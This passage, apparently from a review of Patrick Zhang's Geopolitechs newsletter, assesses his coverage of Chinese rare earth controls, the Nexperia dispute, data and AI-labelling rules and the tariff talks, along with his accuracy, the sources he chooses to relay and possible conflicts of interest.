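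Zhang also gives far more detail than either firm on Announcement 62. The announcement counts hiring, consulting and joint research as possible exports of technology, and bars Chinese citizens from giving material help to foreign rare earth production without a licence. A Chinese metallurgist advising a magnet factory in Vietnam could therefore need a licence. Zhang compares this restriction on citizens to the Biden administration's ban on Americans supporting advanced chipmaking in China.

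The post has no full translation, unlike most of his posts on AI rules. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) provides one for the most important announcement.

### Leverage before the Malaysia talks

American and Chinese negotiators were due to meet in Kuala Lumpur on the last weekend of October. Geopolitechs' *Rare Earth, Software, and Nexperia* (2025), dated 22 October, opens with the claim that both governments were building leverage for the meeting, and most of the post lists examples.

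On the Chinese side, MOFCOM sent out questionnaires in an anti-dumping case against American chips. The commerce minister also met the head of Airbus while Trump was threatening to stop exports of aircraft parts. Zhang also includes a complaint by 55 Chinese consumers against Apple, but says it was probably spontaneous. On the American side, Trump had threatened controls on "any and all critical software" from 1 November. Many people assumed this meant chip-design software. Reuters then reported that the White House was considering a ban on exports to China of anything that contained or was made with American software, from laptops to jet engines. Zhang calls this a "software FDPR", after the foreign direct product rule, and quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirming that such controls were an option if the talks failed.

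Others also saw the rare earth controls as leverage. CSIS had already said that they strengthened Beijing's bargaining position before Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea. Later events support this reading. After the summit, China paused the October controls for a year, and the United States suspended its 50% rule for the same period. The part of Announcement 61 on foreign-made goods never took effect.

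AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported that on 9 November 2026, a day before the pause was due to end, MOFCOM extended it only to 10 January 2027 while the two governments negotiated a longer deal. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026), an unsigned brief, says the licence requirements from April 2025 still apply, including those for dysprosium and terbium, which are used in high-performance magnets. A company that relied on Zhang's October list today would prepare for suspended rules and might overlook the April 2025 requirements.

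### Nexperia

The last part of the 22 October post covers Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips used in almost every car. The Chinese company Wingtech owns it. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government used a 1952 law on the supply of goods to freeze changes to Nexperia's assets and management. An Amsterdam court then suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, and put Wingtech's shares under outside administration. On 4 October MOFCOM barred Nexperia's Chinese plants from exporting certain products, and carmakers in Europe and the United States soon warned of shortages.

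Patrick Zhang sets out this sequence clearly and translates both the Chinese and the Dutch accounts of a call between the two countries' ministers, but he never says why the Dutch government stepped in. Even the Chinese business outlet Yicai Global gives the reason in *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* (2026), which reports that the government was concerned about how Nexperia was run and about Europe's supply of chips. Zhang describes the quick court case as a "legal blitzkrieg", a phrase he takes from "industry observers", and without the government's reasons it looks arbitrary.

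The post recorded early signs that the company was splitting in two. Nexperia's Chinese unit said that a dismissal ordered by the Dutch headquarters had no legal effect in China, and Wingtech warned that the unit might have to act independently and rely more on domestic suppliers.

That is roughly what happened. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, but the court's measures stayed in place. Almost a year later, the head of Nexperia's Chinese unit said it had found other sources of wafers and restarted the Dongguan plant, which used to handle about 70% of Nexperia's shipments, according to *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (Yicai Global, 2026). Nexperia's Dutch management wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly setting up a competing supply chain in China, as reported in *Nexperia takes Wingtech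 to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026). Wingtech is suing for 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in Dongguan and wants control of Nexperia back.

In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims from the Chinese case, with penalties of up to €300 million if it disobeys. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The officials the court put in charge of Nexperia are looking for investors to buy a majority or minority stake, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

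### Speed and accuracy

Zhang covered Nvidia's summons within hours, including the relevant articles of three laws and the history of the Micron case. Yicai Global (2025) carried the news at 13:32 on 31 July, and his post describes the summons as "today" and includes a reply that Nvidia sent to a Chinese newspaper that evening. CSIS was ahead of him on the October controls, publishing its analysis on the day they were announced. His post mentions nothing later than Friday 10 October, so he probably finished it before Mayer Brown published its analysis the following Monday. He had a head start because he had written about the regulation behind Announcement 61 when it came out a year earlier.

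On the Chinese measures, his announcement numbers, start dates and thresholds agree with those of the law firms. Most of his clear mistakes concern people and events outside mainland China. Besides the wrong month for the Chip Security Act, the 22 October post names Mark Liu as chairman of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, although he had retired in 2024. It also calls Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, "Jamison Brewer", probably because of an automatic transcript of Bessent's interview. He also mistranslates the analog chips in the anti-dumping case as "simulation chips"; Chinese uses the same word for "analog" and "simulation".

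A reader can catch errors like these with a quick search. The comparison with American export rules is harder to check. Everything Zhang says about the 0.1% threshold is correct, so only someone who already knows the American figure would notice how different the two rules are.

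## Whose views the newsletter carries and who uses it

Readers can check Zhang's translation of a rule against the Chinese text more easily than they can check his choice of one professor's article over everything else published in China that week. Three posts from early 2025 show whose arguments he passes on and how much he adds to them.

### The debate on American data rules

At the end of December 2024, the US Justice Department issued a rule to keep Americans' bulk sensitive personal data away from six "countries of concern", including China and Russia. Some American experts thought US policy was starting to look like China's. Zhang covered this argument in the Geopolitechs article *Recent U.S. 'data decoupling' rules stirs public debate in China*.

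Zhang's post includes a disagreement among Americans about the rule. He quotes Peter Swire and Samm Sacks, two data policy specialists, who warn that other countries could use it to justify keeping data at home, and that American technology companies would be the easiest target. He then gives the Justice Department's reply that the United States lets data flow freely unless a particular commercial deal threatens national security, while China restricts data exports by default.

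The Chinese side consists mainly of two officials from the same CAC bureau. Hu Xiao, its head, says China controls only personal information and "important data", meaning data of national significance, and lets all other data leave the country freely. Wang Qi, Hu's deputy, says the CAC had completed 285 security assessments of proposed data exports by December 2024, and only 27 had failed, mostly because companies had not obtained proper consent from the people concerned. Wang says the agency had also processed 1,071 filings under standard contracts, another route for exporting personal information, and that applications for assessments fell by about 60% after it relaxed the rules in March 2024.

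These numbers are good evidence that China had loosened its controls, but they do not show how strict the remaining ones are. The pass rate of about 91% covers only completed assessments, and a company that expected to fail could keep its data in China. Hu's reassurance is also incomplete, because almost every consumer business holds personal information, so rules "limited" to such data still affect most of them. Zhang had called China's data laws too vague and too broad in January 2024, but he does not repeat the objection here.

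No Chinese critic appears in the free part of the post, although the headline is about a public debate in China. The unnamed "observers" who find the American rule discriminatory agree with the officials. The rest of the post, including the transcript of Wang's press conference, is for subscribers, so Reletter's description of the newsletter as free is not true of the whole archive.

Zhang's own additions also favour the Chinese side. He describes the American rule as a security review of "any outbound transfer" of bulk sensitive data to the six countries, but it bans or restricts certain kinds of commercial deals, as his summary of the Justice Department's reply implies. He also writes that China's approach now looks "more open, confident, and inclusive" to many people around the world, especially in the Global South. He names none of these people, and his wording is close to how Chinese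 officials describe their own policy.

### A friend's article on AI labels

In March 2025 the CAC and several ministries issued rules requiring labels on AI-generated content, and Zhang published three posts about them on Geopolitechs in three days. *China‘s new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content* introduced the rules. *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explained the accompanying technical standard and how mandatory standards differ from recommended ones. The third post was a full translation of an article by Zhang Linghan, a law professor in Beijing whom the first post had quoted.

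Patrick Zhang calls her a close friend, says she has contributed to consultations on China's AI rules, and recommends her new website on Chinese AI governance. Readers can therefore see that the praise for such rules comes from someone who advises on them.

Her article explains how the labeling system works. An explicit label shows viewers that AI made the content, and an implicit label in the file's metadata identifies the service that produced it. AI services have to add the labels, and platforms check the metadata and add a visible notice. App stores check that apps comply, and users are supposed to declare AI content when they upload it.

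She argues that labelling has become an international consensus and that China leads in practice. Her evidence for a consensus is thin. She cites a UN document that encourages labelling, an American list of technical methods, a Singaporean framework, the EU's AI Act and a British bill that had passed its first reading, which is a formality without debate. Governments may agree that labels are useful, but of these examples only the EU's act legally requires them.

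Her claim that China leads has better support. According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, an assessment of how well the rules work, China's system goes further "on paper" than the EU's system or American companies' voluntary commitments. It is mandatory and has a quantified technical standard.

Zhang Linghan says little about how the labels might fail, and Patrick Zhang adds no comment. A later Geopolitechs post, *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, relays remarks by an official named Yu that show one weakness. To keep costs down, the rules do not require platforms to detect AI-generated content. They rely on users' declarations and on what platforms themselves identify, so someone who removes a label and declares nothing may well go undetected. Yu, whose agency helped write the rules, also says the labels have noticeably reduced the space for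 disinformation. Patrick Zhang presents this as Yu's claim.

The translation also misdates China's measures on generative AI to 2022, a mistake he should have caught. The CAC issued them in 2023. The rest of the sentence suggests that she meant the 2022 rules on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes.

English readers could find the favourable case for the labels elsewhere, in *China's AI Content Labeling Reflects Proactive Global Governance*, which Chen and Cen (2025) published eight days later in Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper. Singer and Sheehan quote a commentary by Zhang Linghan on the same rules and call it "officially sanctioned". The sentence they quote is not in Patrick Zhang's translation, so it may come from a different article, but their description still suggests that her published views on the subject are close to the official ones.

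### Cui Fan on the tariff talks

By the spring of 2025, American tariffs on Chinese goods had reached 145% and Chinese tariffs on American goods 125%, according to China Leadership Monitor. On 2 May China's Ministry of Commerce announced that it was evaluating American offers to negotiate. The same day, Zhang published an English version of an article by Cui Fan, a trade scholar at the University of International Business and Economics, in Geopolitechs under the title *China's leading trade expert*.

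Cui defends the ministry's caution. He argues that Washington was pursuing a "grand encirclement", lining up its allies before approaching China as a group. His evidence includes American pressure on Canada and Mexico to raise tariffs on China, and a Bloomberg report that Washington had asked Japan to join the effort. He thinks American hints about talks were mainly meant to calm the markets and gain leverage over other countries. He says that before agreeing to negotiate, China should check whether Washington is still pressing others to limit their trade with it.

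Cui gave readers a useful and correct warning not to treat China's demand that the United States remove all its unilateral tariffs as a precondition for talks. The talks opened in Geneva on 10 May with the tariffs still in place, and Fortune (2025) reported that they produced a 90-day pause on the higher rates. The headline, which says that talks would be difficult to start if containment continued, looks worse in hindsight because they started eight days later.

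Other Chinese experts had been more optimistic. On 3 April, Porylo reported in *China-US Negotiations Likely Soon* that advisers in China expected talks soon because Trump likes making deals, although a quick settlement looked difficult. They said this before the worst of the escalation, so they were not judging quite the same situation as Cui. CSIS's *PRC Assessments of China’s Trade Policy under Trump 2.0* presents several Chinese views, including those of researchers at a MOFCOM-affiliated institute and the chief economist of the online retailer JD.com. Zhang presents only Cui's view, calls it "thoughtful" and does not mention that others disagreed.

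He also does not mention the fellowship at Cui's university that his about page lists. The link is loose, since the fellowship is at a centre for digital law and Cui works on trade, but he could have disclosed it in a clause.

Readers can also easily mistake who is speaking. After Zhang's short introduction, "I" means Cui, including in a passage about an appearance on the state television channel CGTN. Anyone who sees only an excerpt might think Zhang went on state television to explain the ministry's position. Zhang's disclaimer that all content is his personal view does not help, because he can hardly mean it to cover the articles he translates.

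### Insider knowledge and its limits

Zhang's years in government arguably make the newsletter better. In the post on data rules, he points out that Hu's article was unusual because the CAC rarely explains itself at such length. Readers would not have learned from a translation alone that the agency was worried enough about the American comparison to answer it in public. His explanation of Nvidia's summons and his note on who owns the Yuyuan Tantian account are useful in the same way.

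But Zhang's past as a diplomat and his fellowships at Chinese institutions may also give him reasons to leave things out, as could his job. He does not name his employer, but the American political scientist Jeffrey Ding describes him as an analyst at "a Chinese big tech company" in his own newsletter, ChinAI (*Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs*). If Ding is right, Zhang often writes about the agency that regulates his employer.

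Zhang has still criticised Chinese policy, including Beijing's trade countermeasures and the draft AI companion rules. Geopolitechs also reported that the companion draft had caused "heated discussion" in China's AI community. So he does report dissent, at least on domestic rules still open for comment.

Zhang's criticism of AI rules mostly concerns vague drafting, costs to companies and the rights of users. He does not question the state's power to control AI output. Ding notes that many commentators singled out the companion draft's requirement that training data reflect "core socialist values", but the requirement is not among Zhang's main objections. In the two posts on disputes with Washington, Zhang relays American criticism of American policy but no Chinese criticism of Chinese policy.

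A job at a Chinese technology company might even make Zhang more critical of some rules. Ding argues that policy and compliance staff at Chinese companies push back against the government as a normal part of their job. An analyst at an AI company would have an interest in opposing a rule that made it harder to train on users' conversations. But the objection was not only self-interested, since Chen He, a securities firm's data compliance manager whose article Ding translated, made nearly the same argument about scarce training data.

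The posts show only that Zhang argues with regulators about how rules should work much more often than about what the state is trying to achieve. Readers can't tell from this whether he is being careful, agrees with the government or thinks questions about the state's aims are outside the newsletter's subject. A Western lawyer writing compliance notes on the same rules might avoid those questions too.

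There is no known published criticism of Geopolitechs. That probably says more about its size than its quality.

### Readers and citations

Geopolitechs has no public subscriber count. On its archive page in early May 2025, the 12 latest posts had between 3 and 12 likes each, and eight had six or fewer. For four posts from early 2026, Reletter shows counts of 3 to 15, which are probably also likes. These numbers are small and show no sign of rapid growth, although many people who read a newsletter by email never click on anything.

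Likes are also a poor guide to who uses the posts. The translation of Zhang Linghan's article had only four likes, but it appears in a long reading list on China and AI. Volunteers with experience of Chinese affairs updated the list in mid-2025. It also includes Patrick Zhang's posts on the proposed AI law, the national standard for generative AI services and the AI Safety Governance Framework, and it recommends the whole newsletter under its old name.

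The list's compilers say that including a source does not mean they think it is very good. They warn readers about some sources, noting for example that one article comes from Pekingnology, a newsletter with close ties to the party-state. They give no such warning about Geopolitechs, though they mention that Zhang used to work for the Foreign Ministry. Alongside the translated article on labels, they list a law firm's comparison of the Chinese rules with the EU's, which gives readers a second view.

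Academic use is harder to find. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance Through Comparative Analysis* (2026), a paper on China and the UK, cites what appears to be the first of the three posts on labels. It lists the author as "Geopolitechs", the byline on the posts. Readers who follow the citation have to open the about page to learn that the author is a former Chinese diplomat. There are no known citations in major newspapers.

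The most valuable endorsement comes from Ding, who calls the newsletter "excellent" and quotes its account of the reaction to the companion draft. Zichen Wang's recommendation counts for less, partly because Wang recommends 50 newsletters, including one about Chinese railways and two that Wang edits. Wang may well admire the newsletter, but the recommendation is not independent, because Wang has been deputy secretary-general of the CCG since December 2025 and Zhang is one of its fellows.

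Geopolitechs covers a wider range of subjects, including rare earth controls, than the two newsletters closest to it. *AI Safety in China*, published by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, follows technical safety research, Chinese policy on AI risks and China's positions in international talks. Ding's ChinAI appears roughly once a week and translates Chinese writing about AI from many kinds of authors, including people who post on WeChat. When the companion draft came out, Zhang translated the rule and explained it point by point, which made his coverage more useful to a lawyer who needed to know what it required. Ding linked to an existing translation and instead translated Chen He's critical commentary, which he used to argue that companies would resist and that the final text would change, which it did. His coverage was more useful for understanding how Chinese companies might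 fight the draft.
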